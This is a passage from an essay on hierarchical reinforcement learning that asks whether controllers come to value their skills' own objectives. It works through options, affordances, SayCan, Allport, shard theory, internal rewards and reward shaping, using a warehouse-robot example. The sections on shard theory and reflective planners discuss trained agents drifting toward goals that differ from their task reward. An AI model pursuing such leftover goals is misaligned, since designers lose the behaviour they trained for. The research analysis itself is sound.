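The last row is surprising, since the option-critic method trains its options on the same reward the planner uses. Sutton and colleagues found that it had learned good behaviour only in the states it usually visited, and that some of its options looked random in most other states. Shortest-path options, which ignore the task reward, helped more. In this experiment, whether a skill shared the planner's objective did not determine whether it was useful.

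Planning with primitive actions alone started more slowly than planning with eigenoptions but finished slightly ahead of every other method. That lead may mean little, because the methods were compared by the planner's own estimate of the starting state's value, and several estimates ended above the highest possible value. Both grids are small enough for the agent to keep a separate entry for every square. The experiments show that a planner can use a skill without adopting its objective, but they don't guarantee that the planner's objective and the skill's stay separate in larger systems, where one network does several jobs.

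### Possible and worth doing

The formal definition of "affordance" in reinforcement learning makes a similar separation. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, start from what they call an intent. The name suggests a purpose, but an intent is just a specification of the result an action should have. For each state s, it gives a target distribution I_a(s) over the states that should follow action a. The action satisfies its intent in s to degree ε if the actual distribution is close enough to the target:

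d(I_a(s), P(· | s, a)) ≤ ε

The distance d is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. The affordances are then all the state-action pairs in which the action satisfies its intent.

The same calculation works for the window skill if the target is to end at the window with probability 1. If the robot starts at the shelf and reaches the window 90% of the time but gets stuck behind a pallet the other 10%, the distance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. The skill counts as an affordance at the shelf if ε is 0.2 but not if ε is 0.05.

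Neither definition includes reward. Khetarpal and colleagues give the example of a coffee machine, which affords making coffee even to an agent that must go to sleep soon or has an upset stomach. Drinking the coffee might then have a negative reward, but the agent could still make it. Their affordances therefore stay the same when the task changes, which is close to Gibson's point about the postbox.

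An agent can use affordances to build a partial model, which makes predictions only for the state-action pairs those affordances include. The planner saves computation by treating all other pairs as impossible. In grids with sides of 7 to 25 squares, where actions failed half the time, this made planning significantly faster, especially on the larger grids.

The cost is that the plans may be worse. If the planner simply assumes that every action achieves its intent, the loss in value compared with the best policy is at most

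2εγR_max / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest possible reward for one step. With R_max = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 1.8 points, on a scale where no policy can earn more than 10. With γ = 0.99 the formula gives 198 on a scale of 100, so it guarantees nothing. The loss depends on the accuracy of the predictions, and the skill's training objective doesn't enter into it.

A smaller set of affordances can also improve the agent's plans. When the agent learned its model from only 25 to 200 short stretches of experience, a medium-sized set gave the smallest loss. A very small set ruled out too many useful actions, and a very large one made the agent estimate more than its data could support. With more data, larger sets did better.

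A year later, Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) extended the approach to skills in *Temporally Abstract Partial Models*. They define an option's intent over its whole course, although they expect most useful intents to concern where the option ends. They tested the approach on a simulated taxi that had to collect a passenger on a five-by-five grid and deliver them to one of four stops. The task has 500 states and 75 options, such as driving to a particular square or dropping the passenger there, so a full model has to cover 37,500 state-option pairs.

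The researchers cut this to 4,000 pairs by keeping only the options for picking up or dropping the passenger at the four stops. The agent needed much less experience to learn a good model. A milder cut to 25,000 pairs made no significant difference. When they applied the restrictions only during planning, with the same option model throughout, the success rate did not improve either. Most of the benefit therefore came from better predictions. A classifier that learned which pairs counted as affordances reduced the set further, to 2,000, and the agent still performed well.

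Controllers that learn without a model can benefit from fewer choices too. In *The Paradox of Choice* (Nica, Khetarpal and Precup, 2022), an agent had to collect objects in the right order. Each option learned from a reward for reaching its own object, and the controller learned from the task reward, which came only after the whole sequence. One version of the controller considered only options that were likely to reach their object soon. Another considered every option but multiplied its probability of choosing each one by a score for how likely and how quickly that option would succeed. A third considered every option and did not use the score.

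The first two versions did about equally well with 6 options, but the one with the strict menu did better with 9 and 12. In a separate test with sequences of 3, 5 and 7 objects, only the strict version learned the 7-object sequence. Nica and colleagues think a shorter list of options makes it easier to work out which choice led to a distant reward.

Another agent had no options but earned an extra reward for every object it collected. This gave it a built-in incentive to collect objects, much as the drive reading would describe. It beat the agents with options on the easiest sequence but failed to learn the longest. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the incentive, because this agent also lacked the skills. The controllers with options had no such incentive but still made good use of skills trained to collect objects.

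### A preference for skills that work

Multiplying each skill's score by an estimate of success changes which skills a controller appears to favor. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, an early robot system that does this with a language model as its controller. The system has a list of skills with short descriptions, such as "pick up the sponge". When someone tells the robot that they have spilled a drink, for example, SayCan scores each skill in two ways. The language model estimates how likely the description is to be the right next step for the instruction, and a separate network estimates the probability that the robot would complete the skill from its current position. The system multiplies the two numbers, runs the skill with the highest product and repeats until the highest-scoring entry is "done".

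Suppose one skill has a relevance of 0.5 and a chance of success of 0.5, and another has a relevance of 0.4 and a chance of success of 0.9. The products are 0.25 and 0.36, so the robot runs the second skill even though the language model gives it a lower relevance score. If the first skill's chance of success rose to 0.9, its product would be 0.45 and the robot would switch. Repeatedly choosing the easier skill therefore doesn't prove that the robot has a drive to use it, though someone who knew only the instruction might suspect one.

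A drive in the sense of v would add to a skill's score. In SayCan, a skill with a relevance of 0.01 can't score above 0.01, however reliable it is. With a bonus of 0.3, it could score up to 0.31 and beat the skill that scored 0.25, although it has almost nothing to do with the instruction.

SayCan's controller does use the skill's own objective indirectly, because the network that estimates success is a value function trained on the skill's reward, which is 1 if the robot completes the skill and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected reward is the probability of success, so the controller can use it as a forecast. This works only because the reward measures success. The critic trained in DIAYN estimates how recognisable a skill will be, and a system that multiplied relevance by that estimate would favour distinctive skills for reasons unrelated to the instruction.

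Ahn and colleagues tested the robot on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. It chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of them and carried out 74% successfully. Without the success estimates, the share of correct sequences fell to 67%. The difference was largest for the 11 instructions that depended on the robot's current situation, such as whether it was already holding the can, where the share fell from 64% to 18%. Even so, mistaken success estimates accounted for 35% of the errors.

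The researchers later added skills for opening and closing a drawer by putting them on the list, supplying their success estimates and adding an example to the language model's prompt. The robot planned all 21 drawer requests correctly, although it completed only 33% of them, and its performance on other instructions did not get worse. The affordance reading predicts this result, but the test is an easy one because the language model was not trained on the robot's skills and so had little opportunity to acquire their objectives.

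SayCan is also simpler than the planner in the grid. It picks one skill at a time without predicting the resulting state, so it can pick an easy step over a difficult one that the task requires. That would be short-sighted, but it would not show that the controller valued the easy skill's outcome.

### What the argument needs

The technical case for the affordance reading depends on accurate option models, values computed from task reward alone, and alternatives to the skill.

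If the option model is wrong, the planner can choose a skill that hurts performance on the task. Suppose the model of the window skill predicts that the trip loses no points. The planner then calculates 0 + 7 = 7 points for the window, against 6 for the direct route, so it sends the robot to the window every time and collects only 4. To an observer, the robot would seem to have a drive with v above 2, but correcting the prediction would stop the trips.

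The model does not have to be perfect. In the two-room grid, Sutton and colleagues let the agent learn its models by wandering at random, and planning came close to the best result after about 20,000 steps. Another 30,000 steps made the models more accurate without noticeably improving the plans.

Errors matter more when there are many skills, because a planner that picks the highest estimate tends to pick one that is too high. If two options are each worth 5 points and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the higher estimate averages 5.5. With four such options, it averages 5.875. This bias also explains why some values in the four-room experiment came out above the possible maximum. It favours whichever skill's model overestimates the most, regardless of what the skill was trained to achieve.

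Predictions are most likely to fail in situations outside the training data. Khetarpal and colleagues tested ordinary models on a stronger push towards a wall than any in training, and some predicted that the agent would go through the wall. The agent with learned affordances avoided this mistake because its classifier ruled out the push before the model had to predict the result.

An agent that discovers skills without a task can learn where each skill ends, but it cannot learn the skill's task reward until it has a task. If it still predicts zero reward when the task arrives, it will plan as if no skill incurred a penalty. Sutton and colleagues assume that option models are normally accurate and stable by the time planning starts, but this assumption is least likely to hold just after a new task arrives.

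The requirement that values be computed from task reward alone is stricter, because more experience does not correct a reward that includes something else. Suppose the designers of the warehouse robot add DIAYN's reward to the task reward whenever the robot runs the window skill. At 1.28 points per step, the 3 steps to the window add 3.84 points, raising the window route from 4 to 7.84. The robot now takes the detour even with a perfect option model, so the drive reading would be right about this controller. Further planning only makes the preference more precise, because every update includes the extra reward.

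Old values, such as those of a critic left over from skill training, are less of a problem if the planner uses them only as a starting point. Its updates gradually correct them, as long as it keeps updating the relevant states and no longer adds the old reward.

A planner that has no alternative to a skill may follow the skill's objective even though it gives that objective no weight. If the robot had no single moves and all its skills led past the window, it would visit the window on every delivery, because 4 points would be the best total available. A limited choice of actions, or a skill that the controller cannot interrupt, can have this effect. The planner may also fail at its task. In an example from *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an agent with a fixed skill for opening doors meets a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. The agent could learn that movement if it had access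 to its primitive actions, but if it can only call the skill, it may never open the door, however accurately it predicts the failure.

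## Why a skill might become a goal in itself

A planner that computes its values from task reward alone does not consider a skill's own objective when making choices. Many agents, including people, don't work this way, and psychologists were debating how means become ends long before robots were trained.

### Mechanisms and drives

The American psychologist Robert Woodworth argued in *Dynamic Psychology* (1918) that a mechanism can become a drive. He called any course of behaviour that brings about an adjustment a mechanism, and the process that sets mechanisms going a drive. A hungry animal may have to learn a whole chain of mechanisms before it can eat. Hunger drives all of them at first, but Woodworth thought that parts of the chain could later supply their own drive. He wrote that this happens when a mechanism works fairly well "without having yet become entirely automatic", in a passage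 quoted in Georgene and John Seward's encyclopedia entry *Woodworth, Robert S.*

Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, turned this into a general theory of adult motivation. He argued that motives grow out of earlier motives but stop depending on them, so that any remaining bond is "historical, not functional". One of his examples is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea now that he is a wealthy banker. Another is a workman who cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, although the extra care earns him nothing and may cost him money. The workman fits the drive reading particularly well because he gives something up, as the warehouse robot would if it sacrificed points to visit the window.

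Allport also collected evidence from experiments. Some rats would learn a habit only when they were hungry, but often kept performing it once they were full. Others learned a long, difficult path to a goal and kept using it for a time even after they had learned a short, easy one. In a third experiment, W. C. Olson put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears to make the animals clean them, and repeated the treatment four days later. A month after the start, he could find no irritation under a microscope, yet the rats were still cleaning their ears very often.

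The evidence most relevant to skills comes from people. Allport reports that ability and interest always correlate positively, often strongly. A student may take a course because it is compulsory or meets at a convenient hour, become good at the subject, and end up absorbed in it for life. This example is better evidence that interest can follow skill than the correlation is, since people also practise what they already like. But doing something well also tends to bring praise and success, which may have replaced the original reward without the skill becoming a goal in itself.

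### Persistence without wanting

The rats may have been acting out of habit. Feeding a rat first makes the food temporarily worthless to it, which is a simple form of the devaluation test. The result suggests that the rat was no longer working for food, but it doesn't show that the rat had come to want anything else. Familiar surroundings may just have triggered a familiar sequence of movements.

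A controller can keep to a long path for the same reason. Suppose pallets have blocked the direct route for months, and the warehouse robot's controller has learned estimates of 4 points for the window route and 0 for the direct one. The pallets are then removed, which makes the direct route worth 6. The controller usually picks the route with the higher estimate, but on one delivery in twenty it tries the direct route, and each try removes a tenth of the error in that route's estimate. The estimate is 3.9 after 10 tries and 4.1 after 11. The robot therefore takes the window route on most of about 220 deliveries before the direct route has the higher estimate, even though the controller gives the window no extra weight. The rats also kept to the long path only "for a time".

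Allport expected behaviourists to explain his examples without new motives. One proposal, the circular reflex, was that an act can produce the stimulus for its own repetition, as when a baby keeps throwing down a spoon. Another was that accidental features of a situation become triggers, so an angler who has always fished on fine June days may feel like fishing whenever the barometer rises. Allport objected that such mechanisms leave out how an individual, once motivated, gets round obstacles and holds back competing impulses. This is a good standard for telling a drive from a habit, but the rat experiments he cites don't meet it. His better evidence is that people whom an experimenter interrupts in a task go back to it even against considerable opposition, though that motive disappears when they finish.

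William McDougall, who traced all motives to a few inborn instincts, had published a more damaging objection to Woodworth in 1920. He asked why, if mechanisms turn into drives, skills don't gain more driving force as people perfect them. Adults have practised walking, speaking and dressing for decades, but they mostly do these things for the sake of something else.

Allport accepted most of this. He conceded that "mechanisms may become drives" was an inadequate formulation, and proposed that only skills still in the making have driving power. While learning to walk, a child walks for the sake of walking. A new driver has a strong urge to master the car, but once driving is easy, the skill becomes a means of serving other motives. Interests such as art and science last because nobody ever perfects them. Allport allowed for exceptions, such as people who simply like going for walks. Woodworth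 had already suggested something similar in his condition about automatic mechanisms, although elsewhere in the same book he claimed that any mechanism, once aroused, could supply its own drive.

With this amendment, the theory supports the drive reading much less than its slogan suggests. A skill that has finished training and no longer changes is about as close to a perfected motor skill as a learning agent gets, so under Allport's amended theory it would count as an instrument. The drive reading fits the practice phase better, including the case of the playroom agent, whose intrinsic reward for switching on a light faded as the result became predictable.

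### What reward strengthens

In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, an account of human values that starts from reinforcement. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice from the research centre where Turner worked, illustrates it with a person whose reward system activates when they see a friend smile. A process called credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or telling a joke, and extends them to similar situations. Over time this produces a shard, an influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts.

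The same process would apply to a controller that often uses a skill. Suppose pallets block the aisle, the controller calls the window skill, and the robot delivers its parcel. The task reward strengthens whatever computations led to the call. The next time the controller sees pallets, those computations steer it towards the window a little more strongly, and each successful delivery reinforces them again.

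The extra weight v would then vary with the situation. Suppose it has grown to 3 points when a pallet is in view and stays at 0 otherwise. On a clear floor the robot still takes the direct route, so an engineer who tested it only there would find no drive. If somebody leaves a pallet against a wall, where it blocks nothing, the window route scores 4 + 3 = 7, against 6 for the direct route, and the robot takes the window route.

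Reward could have strengthened either of two things in this example. One is a habit of calling the window skill when a pallet is in view. The other is a preference for plans that end at the window, which would lead the robot to look for another way there if its window skill broke. Pope and Turner have the second possibility in mind for people, and for agents that can predict the results of their actions. They describe shards as bidding for plans. A child who has often enjoyed juice has a juice shard, which bids for any plan that the child expects to lead to juice. But the theory gives no rule for when training will produce a shard that bids for plans and when it will produce only a habit.

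Critics have pointed to that gap. If a shard is any set of computations that reward has strengthened, then every agent that learns from reward has shards, and saying so predicts little about a particular agent. *Shard theory is it true for humans*, a 2024 post, compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience. It finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits known kinds of learning, such as conditioning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make what people learn to value less dependent on the situations in which they were rewarded. For instance, if a person can decide on reflection that juice is bad for their teeth, their history of rewards will not fully explain what they go on to value.

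### Whether a planner would keep its heuristics

A related objection is that capable agents outgrow shards. A rule of thumb works in the situations that produced it but tends to fail elsewhere. An agent that can plan in general terms can examine its own rules of thumb, work out what they were good for, and pursue that directly.

Defenders of this view give the example of somebody who has learned to be on guard when something crunches in the forest at night. On reflection, they realise that the point is to avoid being ambushed by a predator. They can then watch for other signs, such as movement in tall grass, and plan where to camp. In a forest they know has no predators, they may still feel the alarm but will dismiss it. Defenders argue that training should favour agents that reason like this, because they do better in unfamiliar surroundings than agents that only react.

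In the warehouse example, the planner notices that it keeps choosing the window, works out that the window was useful because it led to deliveries, and stops going there when the aisle is clear. Its v falls to zero. The affordance reading would then be right about capable planners and the drive reading about weak ones.

The planner could also draw the wrong conclusion. An agent with no direct access to the task reward has to infer its purpose from its own tendencies, and a long record of going to the window could mean that it wants deliveries or that it wants to be at the window. If it concludes that it wants to be at the window, reflection will have turned a habit into a drive. Even people who expect planners to absorb their heuristics often expect the resulting goal to differ somewhat from the reward that trained the agent.

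Supporters of shard theory also reply that to reject a heuristic, an agent must judge it by something it cares about more. If everything it cares about came from earlier reinforcement, then some shards override others through the planner, and whether the window shard survives depends on its strength relative to the rest. This reply is weak for the planners in Sutton and colleagues' grids, where the designers supply the task reward and the planning rule. It matters for agents that learned to plan during training, because nobody has specified what their planning is for. Neither side has settled the question by experiment, and the arguments are mainly about which kind of mind training would most easily produce.

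### A drive that helps a short-sighted bird

Limits on computing power are another reason to expect drives. An agent with such limits may achieve more of what its designer wants if it also pursues a different goal.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this with a simulated bird that hunts worms on a three-by-three grid. Walls separate the rows into corridors with a dead end on the right. One worm sits at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

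The bird plans by looking a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm is further away than that, every action looks equally good and the bird moves at random. The researchers therefore let its reward include a second term, alongside the reward for eating:

R = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. An action it last took one step ago earns 1 − 1/1 = 0 from the part in brackets, and one it last took ten steps ago earns 0.9. When b is positive, the bird is rewarded for doing what it hasn't done lately, so it explores the corridors systematically. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, the researchers searched for the values of a and b that led the bird to eat the most worms.

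At a planning depth of 0, the bird does not plan, so the reward made no difference. At depths of 8 or more, enough to see a worm from anywhere on the grid, the plain reward for eating was already as good as possible. At depths in between, the added reward term helped greatly. At some depths, a bird with the term did at least as well as a bird that planned two steps further without it.

So the advantage shrinks as planning improves, at least when short plans are the agent's only weakness. In a second experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but could see the worm only when standing on it. It couldn't tell from its observations which corridors it had already searched.

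| Bird | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Gets reward only for eating | 0.009 |
| Gets reward for eating and for neglected actions | 74.5 |
| Keeps track of where the worm could be | 115.3 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms ate almost none. The best reward the researchers found gave neglected actions nearly seven times as much weight as eating. The bird still needed this incentive when it planned deeply, because its model of the world was poor. In a third experiment, the bird could not tell apart two positions inside a dark room. When rewarded only for eating, it kept going in and out on the same side, expecting to emerge on the other. The best reward penalised places where the bird's predictions were poor. With that reward, the bird walked round the room and did almost as well as the best comparison agent.

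Drives are therefore most useful to agents that are weak in some respect, and how weak an agent is depends on its surroundings. A planning depth of 8 is effectively unlimited on nine squares, but an agent that plans much better may still gain from an internal reward if its world is much larger.

An agent may also get the same help without a drive. In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis compared altered rewards with the older remedy of adding an estimate of future task reward to the state where each plan ends. If the planner's only fault is stopping too early, correct estimates fix it completely, and no altered reward can do better.

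Both remedies work on a warehouse robot that looks only three steps ahead. The direct route is clear but takes 4 steps, so from the shelf every three-step plan loses 3 points and ends without a delivery. A bonus of 1 point for reaching the window raises the score of the plan that ends there to −2. The robot then goes to the window, where it can see the bay, and earns 4 points in total, which is better than wandering about. With correct estimates of what each position is worth, it takes the direct route and earns 6. Three steps along that route, it is one step from the bay, a position worth 9, so the plan scores −3 + 9 = 6, while the plan that ends at the window scores −3 + 7 = 4. The estimates give the window only the value of the deliveries it leads to, as the affordance reading requires.

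Altered rewards regain their advantage when the planner makes other errors. Many planners sample a few possible futures because they can't examine them all, which introduces mistakes throughout the plan. With an estimate attached to the final state, two routes get the same score if they earn the same task reward and end in the same place at the same time. An altered reward can give one route a higher score for what happens on the way, so it can correct errors that the estimate can't.

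Better planning also affects small and large drives differently. A robot that looks six steps ahead compares 6 points for the direct route with 4 + 1 = 5 for the window route, so it goes direct despite the 1-point bonus that controlled the short-sighted robot. A bonus of 3 makes the window route worth 7, and the robot takes that detour however far ahead it plans. A designer has less reason to give a strong planner such a drive, but a strong planner that already has one will pursue it more competently.

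The researchers found these birds' rewards through an outside search that kept whatever led to more worms, so none of the birds acquired its drive by practising a skill. Evolution may have done something similar for animals, and a designer could do it for a robot. Ordinary training of a controller on task reward doesn't include such a search over rewards.

### Useful means and leftover objectives

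People who expect skills to carry drives may be claiming that useful means tend to become ends, or that an objective used only to discover a skill becomes an end for the controller. Almost all the arguments above are about usefulness, so they bear on the first claim. The sailor's voyages earned him a living, the rats' long path led to the goal, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that came before a reward. Sorg and colleagues kept a reward only if it produced more worms.

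Suppose the warehouse controller comes to value the window after hundreds of successful deliveries past it. Its history of task reward is enough to explain this, and the same could have happened if an engineer had written the window skill by hand. The drive reading would be correct, because the controller would value the outcome the skill was trained to produce. But the discriminator that once rewarded the skill for being recognisable would not have contributed to that preference.

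With a leftover objective, by contrast, the controller might prefer the window before it had delivered any parcels. Or it might prefer the loading dock, where another skill from the same discovery phase takes it and where it has never earned anything. Usefulness could not explain either preference. Allport's learner drivers are the closest comparison, since they want to master the car before driving is of much use to them, but in his account the urge subsides when they succeed.

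A designer can also leave an exploration reward on during the task because it helps, as it helped the birds, but in that case the means has not become an end. If the designer turns the intrinsic reward off, the old objective can influence the controller only through something kept from skill discovery, such as a reused critic or a network that the skills and the controller share.

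## How a skill's objective can reach the controller during training

A controller's skills have usually finished training before it starts to learn a task, but their objective can still affect what it learns in five ways. The designers may let the controller choose only among the skills, make it run each skill to the end, penalise it for departing from a default choice, keep giving it the intrinsic reward, or build it from the network that learned the skills. Any of these can send the warehouse robot past the window more often than its deliveries require, but they differ in whether the controller comes to value being near the window.

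### A menu with nothing but skills

Designers often remove primitive actions from the controller's options because it learns faster when choosing from a short list of skills. The task reward doesn't change, but if all of a robot's skills lead past the window, it has to pass the window on every delivery, even if it places little or no value on being there.

In their original work on options, Sutton and colleagues compared three agents in a grid of four rooms. One could take only single steps, one could only run options that walk to a doorway, and one could do both. The agents with doorway options reached the goal much sooner at first. But when the goal lay several steps from where any option ended, the agent with only doorway options did worst in the long run. It could reach the goal only by chance while running between doorways, which an observer might have mistaken for a preference for doorways.

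The effect also appears in simulated robots. In *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration*, Gehring, Synnaeve and colleagues (2021) trained two-legged robots to bring parts of their bodies into chosen positions, in an empty world without a task. They used five features: forward position, height, the tilt of the torso and the position of each foot. Each of the 31 possible combinations of features counted as one skill. They then trained controllers, each limited to one skill, on tasks such as jumping hurdles, climbing stairs and kicking a ball at a goal. No skill was best on every task. Controlling the body's position, height and tilt worked well on most of them, but kicking the ball required control of the feet. A controller without that control scores few goals, and this is more plausibly a limit on what it can do than a preference.

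The intrinsic objective matters here because it determines which skills the controller can choose from. Even an ideal learner of distinguishable skills leaves out the best policy for some tasks, as in the example of the slippery warehouse floor.

A restricted menu can also affect the controller's value estimates after the restriction is lifted. A spot on the direct route, two steps from the delivery bay, is worth 8 points to a robot with single moves. If the robot can leave that spot only by running the window skill, which takes three steps from there, the spot is worth 10 − 3 − 3 = 4. Both values are correct for their menus. When the designers restore the single moves, a planner with good models of them will calculate the higher value and take the direct route. A controller that learns by trial and error starts with the old value of 4, so it may keep visiting the window for a while, like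 the controller that kept to the window route after the pallets were gone.

### Running a skill to the end

Besides being limited to a menu of skills, the controller can't choose at every step. In the basic version of options, it commits to a skill and can't choose again until that skill stops. Suppose pallets block the direct route to the bay, so the controller calls the window skill. The skill's first step is also on the direct route, and while the robot takes it, somebody removes the pallets. The committed robot still goes to the window and then to the bay, which takes five more steps and earns 5 points, although going straight to the bay would take three steps and earn 7.

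Sutton and colleagues proposed a remedy. A controller that has learned the value of each option in each state can use those figures while an option is running. Q(s, o) is the value of continuing with option o from the current state s, and V(s) is the value of choosing afresh:

V(s) = Σ μ(s, q) Q(s, q), summed over the available options q

Here μ(s, q) is the probability that the controller picks option q in state s. The interruption rule stops the current option whenever Q(s, o) < V(s). In the example, 5 is less than 7, so the robot turns towards the bay.

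They proved that an agent following this rule does at least as well from every state as the same agent without it, and strictly better from any state where it has some chance of interrupting. When the agent interrupts once, it swaps a continuation for an alternative with a higher value, so if it behaves as before from then on, its return can only rise. The same argument applies to each later choice, so further interruptions never lower the return.

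In one demonstration, an agent crosses an open plane using seven options, each of which heads straight for a landmark. If the agent must follow each option to its end, the best sequence takes 600 steps to reach the goal. If it can interrupt an option to switch to a better one, it cuts corners and takes 474. The best path made of free single steps takes 425, so interruption removes 126 of the 175 extra steps. The other 49 remain because the agent can still only head for landmarks, and because it chooses among them using values calculated as if it would follow every option to its end.

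A second demonstration looks even more like a drive. The agent has to push a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings the mass to rest at position 1, and another, available anywhere beyond 0.5, brings it to rest at 2. An agent committed to finishing each option brakes almost to a standstill at 1, though stopping there brings no reward, and then accelerates again, taking over 200 steps in total. An agent that can interrupt an option switches to the second one on the way to 1 and finishes in 121 steps.

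The rule removes the detour only if the controller doesn't value the skill's destination. If the controller gave the window an extra 3 points, continuing would be worth 5 + 3 = 8, compared with 7 for stopping, and the robot would go on to the window even though it was free to stop. The rule also depends on up-to-date values, because a robot that hasn't noticed the missing pallets has no reason to interrupt the skill.

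Designers still have reasons to make the controller stay with each skill for several steps. Longer skills carry an untrained controller further from its starting point, and with fewer decisions it is easier to tell which one led to reward. Gehring and colleagues let their controllers choose every five steps on most tasks. When the robot had to balance a pole, they let the controller choose at every step, because choosing every five steps would make it react too slowly.

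### A default choice of skill

Many methods give the controller a default, which is a set of probabilities for what it would do without knowing the task, and charge it for departing from them. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the controller's probabilities π and the default's probabilities π₀. In each state the controller then maximises

expected task reward − α × KL(π ‖ π₀)

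where α sets the strength of the penalty. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, study this objective with α equal to 1. The best policy has a simple form. The probability of each choice is proportional to its default probability multiplied by exp(Q/α), where Q is the value of that choice.

Suppose the default gives one skill a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and their values for the task are 1 and 2. With α at 1, the weights are 0.9 × e¹ = 2.45 and 0.1 × e² = 0.74, so the controller picks the worse skill 77% of the time. With α at 0.25, the weights are 49 and 298, and it picks that skill only 14% of the time.

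| α | How often the controller picks the worse skill | Bonus that would have the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 4.39 |
| 1 | 77% | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 14% | 0.55 |

The last column is α × log(0.9/0.1). A controller with an even default and a bonus of that size for the favoured skill would choose each skill just as often. Choice frequencies in one situation therefore can't distinguish a default from a drive.

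Picking the worse skill 77% of the time gives the controller the highest total possible under its training objective, 1.16. Always picking the better skill would earn 2 points but incur a penalty of log(1/0.1) = 2.30, for a total of −0.30. Always picking the worse one would score 0.89.

Staying close to the default is more like a habit for the controller than a second goal, because the penalty depends on which skill the controller calls, regardless of where that skill leads. If the window skill broke and left the robot in the middle of the floor, the penalty would still favour calling it and would give the robot no reason to find another way to the window. *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (2019) likewise calls π₀ the "default or habitual policy".

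The distinction is less clear over several steps, because Q then includes future penalties. A controller that looks ahead will tend to favour places where its default already suits the task, since it can act there without penalty. It might prefer the north aisle for this reason. This is a preference for a place, but it comes entirely from avoiding penalties and disappears if the designers set α to zero and let the controller relearn.

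Whether a default contains anything of the skills' own objective depends on how the designers obtain the default. For an agent that faces several tasks, Tirumala and colleagues show that the best default is a mixture of what the agent does on each task, weighted by how likely that task is given what has happened so far. If nine deliveries in ten needed the window route, the default at the shelf would give that route a probability of about 0.9. This probability reflects how often the route was useful and does not depend on the discriminator that shaped the window skill. The default must also lack some information, or it would copy the policy it is supposed to restrain. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) therefore hides part of the state from the default, so it must learn behaviour that works in many contexts.

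*SkillS* (2022) describes a version of the penalty that involves discovery more directly, because the default is an equal mixture of all the skills trained earlier, applied to single actions. If three of the robot's four skills head north from the shelf, this default gives north a probability of at least 0.75 whatever the task. The selection of skills then biases every movement. *SkillS* describes this as a process in which the default proposes actions and their values then reweight the proposals.

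If the default gives a skill a probability of exactly zero, no value of Q can raise that probability, so the penalty removes the skill from the controller's options.

### Leaving the intrinsic reward on

A restricted menu, commitment and a default can all bring the robot to the window without making the window a new goal for the controller. An intrinsic reward that stays on during task training does make it a goal. As before, a one-off bonus of 3 points for reaching the window makes the detour worth 7 points, against 6 for the direct route. If its usual skill fails, the robot will also look for another way to the window, because reaching it earns the bonus.

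The rule for awarding the bonus matters a good deal. If the robot earned it on every visit, it could repeatedly step away from the window and back, losing 2 points for the moves and gaining 3 each time, without ever delivering anything. If it instead gains 3 points on entering the window and loses 3 on leaving, stepping in and out only wastes moves. A delivery past the window then scores −3 + 3 − 3 − 3 + 10 = 4, the same as without the bonus, and the direct route scores higher.

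This is the simplest case of potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, Φ is 3 at the window and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 1. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the theorem and sets out why it holds. When the agent adds up its discounted rewards, the potential it gains on entering each state cancels the potential it loses on leaving. With γ at 0.99, entering the window earns 0.99 × 3 = 2.97. Leaving costs 3 one step later, which the extra step of discounting also reduces to 2.97. Over an endless run, only −Φ of the starting state is left, and that is the same for every policy. The value of each action falls accordingly:

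Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtraction is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't change their ranking. The controller's estimate for being at the window falls from 7 to 4, because the robot has already collected the bonus by the time it gets there.

The theorem requires the potential to depend only on the state and stay fixed, and F to use the same γ as the agent. The original result also concerns tasks that continue forever with discounting. When episodes end, the final potential can change which plan scores best. If the robot's shift ends in three steps, too soon for a delivery, every plan loses 3 points. But a robot that finishes its shift at the window has gained 3 points from F and never loses them, so it heads there. Setting the potential to zero at the end of the shift, and subtracting the drop from the robot's reward, removes this incentive.

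The theorem also has a converse. A guarantee that covers every environment and task reward requires the added reward to have the potential form, apart from harmless changes such as multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Other bonuses may still do no harm in a particular environment, as with the 1-point bonus at the window for a robot that looks far enough ahead.

Most intrinsic rewards aren't potentials, and many depend on what the agent has seen before. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the theorem to potentials that depend on more than the current state, provided they meet a condition at the end of the episode, and gives a way to convert almost any intrinsic reward into this form. The conversion lets the intrinsic rewards accumulate and subtracts them all at the last step, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains.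 The original intrinsic reward must not depend on actions the agent takes later. The robot would keep its 3 points from the window until the delivery, then lose them. The bonus can still draw an inexperienced robot towards the window during learning. The guarantee covers only the optimal policies, so a controller that stops learning early may not have connected the late deduction with the detour.

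### When two harmless rewards combine badly

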